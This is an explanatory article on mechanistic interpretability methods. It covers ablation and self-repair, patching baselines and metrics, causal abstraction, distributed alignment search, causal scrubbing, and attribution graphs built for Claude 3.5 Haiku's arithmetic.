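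The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts. For each prompt, they measured every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer by applying the unembedding matrix to that layer's output. They then replaced one attention layer's output at the last position with its output on other prompts, and measured the later layers' direct effects again. Without compensation, ablating a layer should lower the logit by at least as much as the loss of its direct effect, since the ablation may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. For most layers, the logit fell by less than this.

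In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which often lower the top answer's logit in the intact model, lowered it less when an attention layer no longer promoted that answer. Together, these two effects restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers. Their relative sizes changed with depth, and at layer 23 of 32, almost the whole response came from MLP layers lowering the logit less.

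So the version of the numerical example in which B rises from 2 to 5 is fairly realistic. B makes up 3 of the 4 points lost by ablating A, or 75%. If B made up 70%, ablating A would lower the score by 1.2 points instead of 4. Compensation hides most of a component's contribution but usually not all of it.

An ablation with no effect can also mean something quite different. *The Hydra Effect* uses a toy model in which a component has the value x = u, where u is the input, and the output is y = x + f. Both of the following choices of f make the output the same with and without the component:

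- Erasure: f = −x. With u = 5, the component adds 5, a later one subtracts 5, and y = 0. If we set x to 0, y is still 0.
- Self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise. With u = 5, the component adds 5 and y = 5. If we set x to 0, the later component adds 5 instead and y is still 5.

The component is unnecessary in both cases. With erasure, its output never reaches the answer, while with self-repair, it produces the answer unless it is ablated. Observing that ablation has no effect is not enough to distinguish the two cases. An experimenter can distinguish them by also measuring the later components' contributions before and after the ablation, as the Chinchilla researchers did.

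With self-repair, it's unclear which component we should count as the cause of the answer. Philosophers call this kind of case preemption. If two people throw stones at a bottle and the first stone breaks it, the first throw caused the break, even though the second stone would have broken the bottle a moment later. By the same reasoning, layer 18 produces part of the answer in the intact network, even though the network could produce the answer without it. This seems the better description if we want to know how the network normally works, but the ablation result is the relevant one if we want to know what would happen after the layer was removed.

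It is unclear why training produces self-repair, since nobody ablates a model in normal use. The researchers conjecture that training updates occasionally break a component, which would make it useful for other components to compensate. Their experiment removed whole layers, so it doesn't identify which heads compensate or what in the residual stream they respond to.

### The corrupted prompt, the baseline and the metric

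A patching experiment can only find components that handle whatever differs between the clean and the corrupted prompt. There are several ways to corrupt the Mary and John sentence, and Heimersheim and Nanda explain that each traces different information.

| Names in the prompt, in order | Expected answer | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John (clean) | Mary | |
| Mary, John, Mary | John | Which name is the answer and where it stands |
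| John, Mary, Mary | John | Which name is the answer, but not where it stands |
| Mary, John, Alice | None in particular | Whether a name occurs twice |

Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice of corruption matters. They counted a head as found if its patching effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. Most of their methods found only one of the three name movers when they corrupted the second "John", but almost every method found all three when they corrupted the first two names instead. The name movers matter equally to the behaviour in both cases, so a head that doesn't show up in one such experiment may well show up in another.

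They also compared two ways to corrupt a token. One replaces it with a similar token, such as one name with another. The other adds random (Gaussian) noise to its embedding, as in causal tracing, a well-known method for locating facts. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the effect of restoring MLP layers peaked around layer 16 with noise, and the peak was two to five times higher than with token replacement.

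Both methods corrupt the same word, but they give different results because replacing a name leaves an ordinary sentence, while adding noise to its embedding produces an input unlike anything the network met in training. On clean prompts, the name movers placed an average of 58% of their attention on "Mary". Swapping the names reversed which name received more attention, whereas noise left attention split, with 26% on "Mary" and 21% on the first "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads then brought the normalised logit difference to 1.04 after a name swap, but only to 0.49 after noise. These heads are thus jointly sufficient relative to the name-swap baseline, but only about half sufficient relative to the noise baseline. Noise also made one duplicate token head look harmful, although other evidence shows that the head helps.

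Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens where possible, which seems right for studying how the network works on normal text. They don't call the results from noise illusory, however, and noise didn't always give the sharper peak, since token replacement did in some arithmetic tasks. The strength of the noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that with slightly weaker noise than causal tracing originally used, the model can still answer the noised prompt correctly, which leaves little to restore.

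Ablation raises the same problem, because zero is an arbitrary value for a component's output. Suppose that a head outside a proposed circuit adds the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt, and that the circuit's heads depend on this vector. The circuit then fails if we set everything outside it to zero, but passes if we set everything outside it to its average, which preserves the vector. The same heads are faithful by one test and unfaithful by the other, so a faithfulness score means little unless we know which ablation produced it. Using averages also has a weakness, because the average of many activations may not resemble any activation that the network computes.

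The metric also introduces distortions, because equal changes in the logits don't produce equal changes in probability. If only two answers are possible, raising the logit difference from −5 to −3 raises the right answer's probability from 0.7% to 4.7%, but raising it from −1 to 1 raises the probability from 27% to 73%. A component that always adds 2 to the logit difference will therefore look minor or decisive depending on what the other components have already contributed.

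Measuring effects by probability can also miss harmful components. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the average probability of "Mary" in the corrupted run was only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. They detected such a head only if the drop reached about 0.027. They therefore missed one of the two negative name movers, which had an effect of −0.022, but found it when they used the logit difference.

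The logit difference has a different weakness when the corrupted prompt has a definite wrong answer. Suppose the clean score is 6 and swapping the names makes the corrupted score −6. A patch that merely scrambles the network, so that Mary and John get equal logits, gives a score of 0. The normalised score is then (0 + 6) / (6 + 6) = 1/2, and the patch appears to restore half the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda still trust the logit difference most, but they advise checking each answer's logit separately and computing several metrics, which takes little extra work once the runs are done.

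### Finding the gates in a real network

If noising misses ORs and denoising misses ANDs, running both should reveal which arrangement a network uses. Chen and colleagues searched the edges between components of the smallest GPT-2 for one circuit by noising and another by denoising, then compared the two. They labelled edges found only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as ADDER, meaning that each contributes separately.

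As a check, they removed edges from components with two incoming edges and used the KL divergence to measure how each component's effect on the output changed. For AND gates, the effect was 0.50 with both edges in place and at most 0.04 with either one removed. For OR gates, it fell only from 0.28 to 0.27. For ADDER gates, it fell from 0.65 to 0.32 or 0.36, so each edge accounted for about half. This is the expected pattern, but the check isn't fully independent, because they had used similar interventions to sort the edges.

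Better support comes from comparing the gates with the roles that Wang and colleagues had already assigned to the heads. AND gates mostly joined heads with different roles. For instance, induction heads needed input from both duplicate token heads and previous token heads. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. Heads that back each other up should share a role, and the sorting procedure did not use the roles.

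The gates also explain why automated searches can return a different circuit each time. A greedy search that uses noising tests the edges one by one and permanently removes any that seem not to matter. In an OR gate, it removes the first edge it tests, which makes the second edge essential. The order of testing therefore determines which edge the search keeps, and either resulting circuit is faithful but leaves out half of the gate.

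Chen and colleagues work out the smallest circuit that meets each criterion. A circuit that reproduces the behaviour as faithfully as possible needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. A circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour needs every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate. Researchers who want to know what is enough to produce an answer should therefore expect to find a different circuit from those who want to remove an ability.

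Searching in both directions at once improved completeness. On the Mary and John task, the researchers removed circuits of 2,000 edges from the network. With a fast search method that estimates effects from gradients, the network's remaining accuracy was 35% when the search used noising alone and 14% when it used both directions. With a greedy search, the figures were 34% and 24%.

But the labels depend on the search. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, many ADDER edges appear only in the noising circuit and are mislabelled as AND, so the researchers keep the two circuits about the same size. Even then, the greedy search found similar numbers of all three types. A method that learns which edges to keep found far more ADDER edges than edges of the other two types, so the proportions can't be read as a property of GPT-2 itself.

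Both searches also miss some arrangements. In an exclusive-or (XOR), the output is 1 if exactly one of A and B is 1, and 0 otherwise. If the clean prompt sets both to 1 and the corrupted prompt sets both to 0, the output is 0 in both runs. There is then no difference in output for patching to trace, although changing either component alone would flip the output.

### Punctuation as a test case

Researchers can ask the same questions about token positions. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) tested whether models gather information at full stops and question marks. They trained three small models, from the GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma families, to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" with true, false or unknown. To test necessity, they set only the activations at the punctuation marks in one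 layer to zero. To test sufficiency, they set the activations at every other position to zero instead.

In GPT-2, the punctuation marks were both necessary and sufficient in five of the 12 layers. This held for one layer in DeepSeek and none in Gemma, where punctuation was sufficient but not necessary in three layers. Generalizing from GPT-2 to all language models would therefore have been wrong for the other two models tested. In the late layers, the GPT-2 result is also less surprising than it looks, because the question mark comes at or near the end of these prompts, and a model with a causal mask has to bring the information it needs to the last position before it can answer.

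At layer 4, GPT-2 did well when Chauhan and colleagues left only the question mark intact, but badly when they zeroed only the full stops, leaving the question mark and all the other words. They then kept the question mark, zeroed the full stops and varied how many of the other tokens they kept. The model did well when they kept one in 15 of those tokens and got worse as they kept more. They suggest that the other tokens "dilute" the information at the question mark, but they haven't identified a mechanism.

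In logic, a sufficient condition stays sufficient whatever else is true. The layer 4 activation at the question mark was sufficient when the activations at almost all other positions were set to zero, but not once most of them were restored. It was therefore sufficient only relative to a baseline of zeros, which is very far from anything that occurs in normal use. Exchanging activations between ordinary sentences would be a fairer test of what the question mark contributes.

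## When is a simpler algorithm a correct causal model of a network?

A simpler algorithm is a correct causal model of a network if interventions on the algorithm and the matching interventions on the network always have matching effects. Giving the same answers on ordinary inputs is not enough, because different algorithms can compute the same answers.

A circuit like the one for indirect objects lists the parts that matter and describes a role for each. A causal model also gives each variable definite values and a function that computes them, so it predicts the results of interventions that nobody has tried. One such model is the algorithm "identify the landmark, then look up its city". A list of important parts would be enough to lead us to expect that ablating the landmark will ruin the answer. But the algorithm also implies that changing the landmark from the Eiffel Tower to the Colosseum,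 and nothing else, will change the answer to "Rome". If the network answered "Berlin" instead, the component that represents the landmark would still matter, but the algorithm would be wrong.

### Two algorithms and one network

The standard example is hierarchical equality, a task psychologists use to study abstract reasoning. Given two pairs of objects, the task is to decide whether both pairs stand in the same relation, so the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. With four inputs that are each 0 or 1, the obvious algorithm is

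B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

Another algorithm could compare A₁ with A₃ and A₂ with A₄, and then compare the two results. Both output 1 exactly when the number of ones is even, so they agree on all 16 inputs, and we can't tell from a network's behaviour which one it uses.

In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues construct a small network for this task. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each and one output:

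h₁ = ReLU(xW₁)

h₂ = ReLU(h₁W₂)

y = ReLU(h₂W₃)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. If we multiply out the matrices, W₁ gives the four units of the first hidden layer,

u₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and u₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

u₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and u₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

W₂ gives the four units of the second,

v₁ = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − u₃ − u₄) and v₂ = ReLU(u₃ + u₄ − u₁ − u₂)

v₃ = u₁ + u₂ and v₄ = u₃ + u₄

and W₃ gives the output,

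y = ReLU(v₁ + v₂ − 0.99v₃ − 0.99v₄)

If p = |x₁ − x₂| and q = |x₃ − x₄|, this all reduces to

y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

When each input is 0 or 1, y is 0.01 if exactly one pair matches and 0 otherwise. We therefore read y = 0 as the answer 1 and any positive y as the answer 0.

To compare the network with the algorithm, we use an alignment map that matches B₁ to the first two units of the first hidden layer and B₂ to the last two. Each variable is 1 when its two units are equal. The second hidden layer doesn't correspond to anything in the algorithm. We can then run the network on one input and replace the values of the first two units in the first hidden layer with their values from another input.

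| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0, 1), first pair from (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0, 1), first pair from (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

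On (1, 1, 0, 1), the algorithm has B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, so C = 0. Taking B₁ from (1, 0, 0, 1) changes it to 0, which makes C = 1, and the network's answer also changes to 1. This test is easy because both inputs end in the same pair, so the swap reproduces the run on (1, 0, 0, 1). Taking B₁ from (0, 1, 1, 1) is a harder test. That input and the original both give 0, but under the algorithm, combining them should give 1, and the network's answer is also 1.

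The minus signs in W₃ are essential. With +0.99, y would be 1.98 after either swap, and the network would wrongly answer 0.

The rival algorithm does not correctly describe this network, because it uses a variable that records whether x₁ = x₃, and the hidden units can't encode that variable. Every hidden unit is zero on both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), but x₁ equals x₃ only in the first.

### The general condition

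Call the network L, for low-level, and the algorithm H, for high-level. Let i be an intervention on the network and Run(Lᵢ) the full set of values the network then computes. We also need two translations. The function τ converts the network's values into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω converts interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an exact transformation of L if

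τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In other words, we can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention and run the algorithm, and we must end up with the same values. Choosing an input also counts as an intervention, so the condition includes ordinary behaviour.

The translations must cover every value and intervention of the algorithm, but they can leave out some of the network's. Even the small example needs this exception. Suppose we set the first hidden pair to (1, 1) while the last two inputs match. The two units are equal, so the alignment map would give B₁ = 1 and the algorithm would answer 1, but the network computes y = 0.02 and answers 0. No input produces (1, 1), because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive. Geiger and colleagues therefore limit the comparison to values that occur when the network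 processes some input.

The algorithm is a correct causal model for inputs of 0 and 1, but not for all real numbers. On (0, 1, 0, 0.004), for example, neither pair matches, so the output should be 1, but y is about 0.002 and the network outputs 0.

This example is a constructive abstraction, a kind of exact transformation in which each variable of the algorithm has its own group of network variables. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proves that three operations are enough to build any such alignment. Here we drop the second hidden layer, merge the units of each hidden pair into one variable, and merge that variable's values so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both count as "different".

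Merging a network's values can discard information the network uses, as happens in one of the paper's own examples. A network computes the larger of two positive numbers as (|x₁ − x₂| + x₁ + x₂)/2, with one pair of units for the difference and a separate unit for the sum. The paper reduces the pair to a single bit that records whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂, and the simple model outputs whichever number the bit selects. This model gives the right answer on every input. But if we run the network on (5, 1) and replace the pair's values with those from (1, 3), the network outputs (2 + 6)/2 = 4, while the simple model, given the bit from (1, 3), selects x₂ and outputs 1. The simple model fails the paper's condition because the bit leaves out the size of the difference, which the network uses.

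### When the variables lie between the neurons

Trained networks rarely give each variable its own group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty with a two-unit network that computes "x₁ and x₂":

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The hidden units hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes both. If we run the network on (0, 1) but take h₁ from (1, 1), the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the answer is no. If this swap had the same effect as changing x₁ to 1, the answer would be yes.

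If we undo the rotation first, the two coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂. Replacing the first coordinate with 1 and rotating back gives a sum of 1.88, so the answer is now yes. The network does compute "and" from two separate variables, but they don't correspond to individual neurons.

An invertible change of coordinates like this is called a translation. An algorithm is an "abstraction under translation" of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of the network in some permitted set of coordinates. In the computational-explanation paper, Geiger and colleagues propose this as the definition of implementing a computation for any system, including a brain.

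The definition depends heavily on which translations we permit. The same paper describes a circuit for hierarchical equality that computes B₁, separately computes the whole answer D from all four inputs, and outputs D. Overriding B₁ in this circuit has no effect on the output. But we can recover B₂ from B₁ and D, since B₂ is 1 exactly when B₁ and D are equal. This gives an invertible translation under which the circuit counts as implementing the original algorithm. The intervention that matches "set B₁ to 0" then has to rewrite the function that computes D, which seems like too large a change if the circuit already uses B₁. Most interpretability work permits only linear translations, such as rotations. With no restriction, the relation can become trivial.

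### Interchange interventions and their score

The swaps in the example are interchange interventions. In an interchange intervention, the researcher patches activations from a run on a source input into a run on a base input, then makes the same swap in the algorithm. The algorithm's output is the prediction, which the researcher compares with the network's output. With several source inputs, the researcher can change several variables at once.

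Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps for which the two outputs agree. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swaps have no effect, and IIA measures how accurately the algorithm predicts the network's ordinary answers. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for all variables means that every possible intervention has the same effect in both models. "Possible" here covers swaps of the aligned variables, not every change a researcher could make to the network.

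*Causal Abstraction* includes a larger version of the hand-built network, in which each position holds one of three shapes instead of one of two values. Four positions give 3⁴ = 81 inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 swaps for each intermediate variable alone and 81³ = 531,441 for both together. A computer check confirmed that the condition holds for every swap.

In the version with 16 inputs, an IIA of 50% is no evidence for the algorithm, because swapping a part of the network that does nothing would give the same score. Such a swap never changes the network's answer, and the algorithm predicts no change for the half of sources that have the same B₁ as the base.

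### Learning the alignment

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes how researchers in early applications of causal abstraction had to guess which alignments to test, and could miss existing structure if they guessed wrong. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds an alignment through training instead of guessing.

1. Choose an algorithm, a place in the network (such as one layer at one token position) and a number of dimensions k for the variable.
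2. Start with some rotation matrix R.
3. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and rotate both activations at the chosen place.
4. Replace k coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the source. Rotate the result back and let the rest of the network run.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm to get the predicted answer, and measure how far the network's output is from it.
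6. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce this error, and repeat with other inputs. The network's own weights stay fixed.

If h_b and h_s are the base and source activations, and P keeps the k chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero, the activation after the swap is

h* = R⁻¹[(I − P)Rh_b + PRh_s]

After training, the researcher computes the IIA, preferably on new pairs of inputs, because a large rotation matrix can fit its training swaps by chance. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) uses new pairs.

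The 2023 paper tested DAS on networks trained to solve hierarchical equality perfectly, with random vectors as objects. In the first layer of a network with 16 units per layer, the algorithm with both equality variables reached an IIA of 1.00. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60, and the nearest alignment with individual neurons reached 0.73. DAS reached 0.57 in the second layer and 0.50 in the third, so the two equality variables seem to be separately available only in the first layer. These scores were measured on the swaps used in training, but the same procedure could not get above chance on a small untrained network.

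Geiger and colleagues also tested whether the network stored the relation "these two objects are the same" or stored both objects and compared them later. They trained a second rotation to extract the first object's identity from the equality subspace. This rotation scored about 0.51, which is chance, so the network appears to represent the relation itself.

BERT gave a different result on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. Swapping the variable that represents whether one word entails the other gave an IIA of 1.00 in layer 9. But this time the second rotation extracted a single word's identity with an IIA of 0.97 or 0.98. The representation therefore held the identities of the two words rather than the relation itself, which later layers could work out from them. So even a perfect IIA for a variable doesn't establish that the network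 has computed that variable by that layer.

### Alpaca and the price brackets

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned to follow instructions. They asked it to say yes only if an item's price fell within a given range, such as $1.30 to $8.55, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. Alpaca's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so testing every possible number of dimensions, k, was impractical. The researchers instead used Boundless DAS, a version of the method that learns k along with the rotation.

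The table compares four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. Its last column puts each algorithm's score on a scale from 0% (the approximate score of a random rotation) to 100% (Alpaca's task accuracy).

| Variable swapped | Best IIA | Random rotation | Position in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | 0.50 | 114% |
| Is it above the lower limit, and is it below the upper? (two variables) | 0.86 | 0.50 | 103% |
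| Midpoint of the bracket | 0.70 | 0.60 | 40% |
| The bracket itself | 0.72 | 0.60 | 48% |

Scores can exceed 100% because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake Alpaca would otherwise have made. Each IIA is the best result across many layers and positions and three training attempts, so all four are somewhat inflated.

Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the price against each limit and combines the results. The two successful algorithms are compatible, since removing the upper-limit variable from the second gives the first. The other two clearly do worse but still score well above the floor, so the experiment compares the algorithms without completely describing how Alpaca solves the task.

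The strongest support for the causal model is that the rotation also works in new situations. A rotation trained on the bracket $5.49 to $8.49 had an IIA of 0.95 on the bracket $2.51 to $5.51, as high as Alpaca's accuracy there. Adding irrelevant text before the question lowered the score only to 0.83, and so did asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". If the rotation had only picked out directions that push the model towards the word "yes", it should have failed the "True" and "False" test.

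Boundless DAS also reached an IIA of 69% on a randomly initialised network of the same size, which can't do the task. That is slightly more than the 66% from always giving the most common answer, and it dropped to zero on the tests with new situations. A search this flexible can find some apparent structure in noise, so it is essential to test the result beyond the swaps used in training.

Wu and colleagues claim that an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. A low IIA is harder to interpret. The network may represent the variable nonlinearly, so that no rotation can isolate it, or the researchers may not have thought of the right algorithm.

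### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduces a second kind of test, which treats an explanation of a network as a claim about which activations we can replace without changing the network's behaviour. If an activation matters only because it records whether two parts of the input match, we should be able to swap its value between any two inputs where those parts match and get the same behaviour.

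To test an explanation, researchers can replace activations throughout the network with their values on randomly chosen inputs. The replacement can come from any input if the explanation treats the activation as irrelevant. If the explanation assigns the activation to a variable, the replacement must come from an input that gives that variable the same value. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains after these replacements.

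In the hierarchical-equality network, take the input (1, 0, 0, 1), for which the answer is 1 because neither pair matches. We can replace the first hidden pair with its value on (0, 1, 1, 1), whose first pair doesn't match either, and the second hidden pair with its value on (1, 1, 1, 0), whose second pair doesn't match. The first hidden layer changes from 1, 0, 0, 1 to 0, 1, 1, 0, but the answer is still 1. If we had wrongly claimed that the first pair was irrelevant, we could also have used the first hidden pair's value on (1, 1, 0, 1), and the answer would have changed to 0. The answer would change in this way for about half of all random inputs.

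An interchange intervention usually tests whether a swap changes the answer in the predicted way, while causal scrubbing tests whether the answer stays the same. Scrubbing also randomises everything the explanation leaves out, whereas an interchange experiment normally keeps those parts as they are in the base run. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues therefore present scrubbing as a way to evaluate claims about what information is present at every part of a model and how the model combines it.

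But scrubbing uses the simple algorithm only to select replacement inputs, and never compares the algorithm's answers with the network's. Suppose we reverse the last step of the algorithm, so that C = 1 when B₁ and B₂ differ. Every answer is now wrong, and the algorithm's IIA would be zero. But the same inputs still agree on each variable, so scrubbing makes the same replacements and gives the same score. Scrubbing is therefore a good test of which information the network uses and where, but not of the functions the network applies to that information.

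### Many methods, one definition

*Causal Abstraction* argues that most interpretability methods test whether a simple causal model is an abstraction of the network, and that they differ mainly in which model they use.

| Method | Simple causal model |
|---|---|
| Behavioural methods, such as LIME, which imitates a network's answers near one input | Input → output |
| Causal mediation analysis | Input → mediator → output, with a direct arrow from input to output unless mediation is complete |
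| Ablation, concept erasure, circuit analysis and causal scrubbing | Input → output, plus an on/off switch that also affects the output |
| Distributed alignment search | Any algorithm the researcher proposes, after a rotation |

Path patching also fits the framework, as a series of interchange interventions in which one swap supplies the values for the next. The paper treats principal component analysis, probes and sparse autoencoders as ways to find new coordinates, which researchers must then match to variables. Sparse autoencoders rewrite an activation as a combination of many features, most of them inactive. This translation is only approximate because it never reconstructs the activation perfectly. The paper also extends the framework to causal tracing and steering, in which researchers change activations to control a model's behaviour.

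The shared definition makes it easier to compare what each method can show. The simple model behind an ablation study has a variable for whether the researcher removed a concept, but none for the concept itself. As Geiger and colleagues acknowledge, such a study can show whether a network uses a concept but not how. A successful ablation and a successful alignment search both count as causal abstractions, but only the search shows what values the concept's variable takes and how the network uses them.

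### When the match is imperfect

A trained network almost never matches a simple algorithm exactly, so researchers measure how faithful the algorithm is. The framework lets them choose how to score the similarity of two results, which interventions to test and how often, and how to summarise the scores. IIA is the average score when two results count as similar only if their outputs are identical.

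How we score the swaps and which swaps we test can change whether an algorithm counts as a correct model. An algorithm that fails on one swap in 100 scores 99% on average but fails a worst-case measure. A worst-case measure makes more sense if we want to rule out a rare but dangerous behaviour. Which swaps we test matters just as much. If 90% of them leave the variable unchanged, even aligning the variable with an irrelevant part of the network will score 90%.

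An imperfect score also doesn't distinguish a network that follows the algorithm with a few exceptions from one that does something else that often gives the same results. Wu and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by testing Alpaca only on prompts it got wrong. The algorithm with both limits still had an IIA of 0.71, and they suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism there and narrowly misses the right answer. They compare 0.71 with a task accuracy of zero, but IIA would be well above zero even if the swaps had no effect, because an unchanged wrong answer agrees with the algorithm whenever the algorithm predicts a changed answer. The comparison therefore overstates the evidence for a shared mechanism.

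Even if we knew every exception to an algorithm, we would still have to decide whether to include them in it. Suppose a network for hierarchical equality treats one particular pair of different objects as the same. Adding this exception to the algorithm would make the match perfect. In the paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues point out that the network, strictly speaking, then implements the algorithm with the exception. But by that standard the network never makes a mistake, since whatever it does is part of its algorithm. If we keep the simpler algorithm, we can say that the network gives the wrong answer because it misrepresents the two objects as the same. The exact version is better for predicting what this network will do, while the simpler one is better for explaining its successes and errors.

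## Can the computation on a single prompt be drawn as a causal graph of features?

Researchers can draw an exact causal graph of features for a single prompt, but only for a substitute network that they build to match the original on that prompt. They have to intervene on the original network to learn whether the graph also describes it.

Distributed alignment search starts with an algorithm and looks for its variables in the network. To build an attribution graph, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) instead break the computation on one prompt into many small parts, work out how these affect each other, and only then look for an algorithm in the result. They developed the method at Anthropic on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

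### Building the substitute

Neurons make poor building blocks because many respond to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues instead train a much larger set of units, called features, to imitate the MLP layers. Each feature is active on few tokens, and many respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital". A transcoder is a set of features that approximates an MLP's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) contrasts this with a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs activations but doesn't imitate the step from input to output.

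Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k up to and including ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ(ℓ) approximates the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared error of ŷ(ℓ) across all layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, about 88 of which were active per token.

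When these features replaced all the MLP layers in the 18-layer model, its top prediction stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because it included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. But errors also build up, since each layer passes slightly wrong inputs to the next. *DifFRACT* (2026) found a similar loss in an image generator. With all 32 of its MLPs replaced, the generator's pictures kept their overall composition but differed in textures and small objects.

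A substitute that often gives a different answer is a poor guide to any particular prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each one:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Replace the MLPs with features, but hold every head's attention proportions and the denominators in layer normalisation at their recorded values.
3. At each layer and position, add the difference between the MLP's true output and the features' approximation. With these error terms, the substitute's activations and output match the original exactly.
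4. Compute the direct effect of each active feature on each later one.
5. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges that most influence the output.
6. Perturb features in the original model and check whether the effects agree with the graph.

Holding attention and normalisation fixed makes the effects in step 4 simple to compute. For a source feature s and a target t,

effect of s on t = a(s) × w(s→t)

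where w(s→t) adds up all the linear routes between them, through the residual stream and through heads whose attention proportions are now constants. A feature's total input, before the threshold, is then the sum of the edges that enter it. The result is a structural causal model with token embeddings, features, error terms and output logits as its variables. The error terms have no parents, so nothing in the graph explains them.

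Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune the graph, the researchers estimate each node's influence on the output along all paths and keep the nodes that account for about 80% of it. This typically removes about nine in ten nodes. They then group similar features by hand. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that takes images as well as text.

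### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The prompt "calc: 36+59=" is a good example because Ameisen and colleagues could run all 10,000 problems with two numbers from 0 to 99 and see which ones activated each feature. In the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, several paths run in parallel. On one path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which supports sums ending in 5. Other paths use the approximate sizes of the two numbers to support a sum of about 92. The paths combine near the output to give 95.

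The network needs an intermediate feature such as "6 + 9", which recognises a particular combination of numbers, before it can represent the sum. Each number contributes separately to a feature's input, and the contributions are added. A feature that detected every sum of 5 in one step would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But the inputs for those two problems add up to the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature would also be active for at least one of these, although neither sums to 5.

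To test the graph, the researchers set features in the original Haiku to the negative of their normal values. When they inverted "ends in 6", the later features for the last digit became weaker, while those for the approximate sum mostly stayed the same. Inverting the features for approximate size weakened the later features for the approximate sum and left those for the last digit mostly unchanged. This is good evidence that the two paths are largely separate in the original model.

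The changed answers are harder to explain. With "ends in 6" inverted, Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, inverting "ends in 9" should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The graph correctly predicts which features depend on which, but it doesn't provide an algorithm for predicting the answer after an intervention.

### From the substitute to the original

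The error terms guarantee that the substitute matches the original exactly, so the match is not evidence for the graph. A substitute whose transcoders had no features would match just as well, because the error terms would supply the entire output of every MLP.

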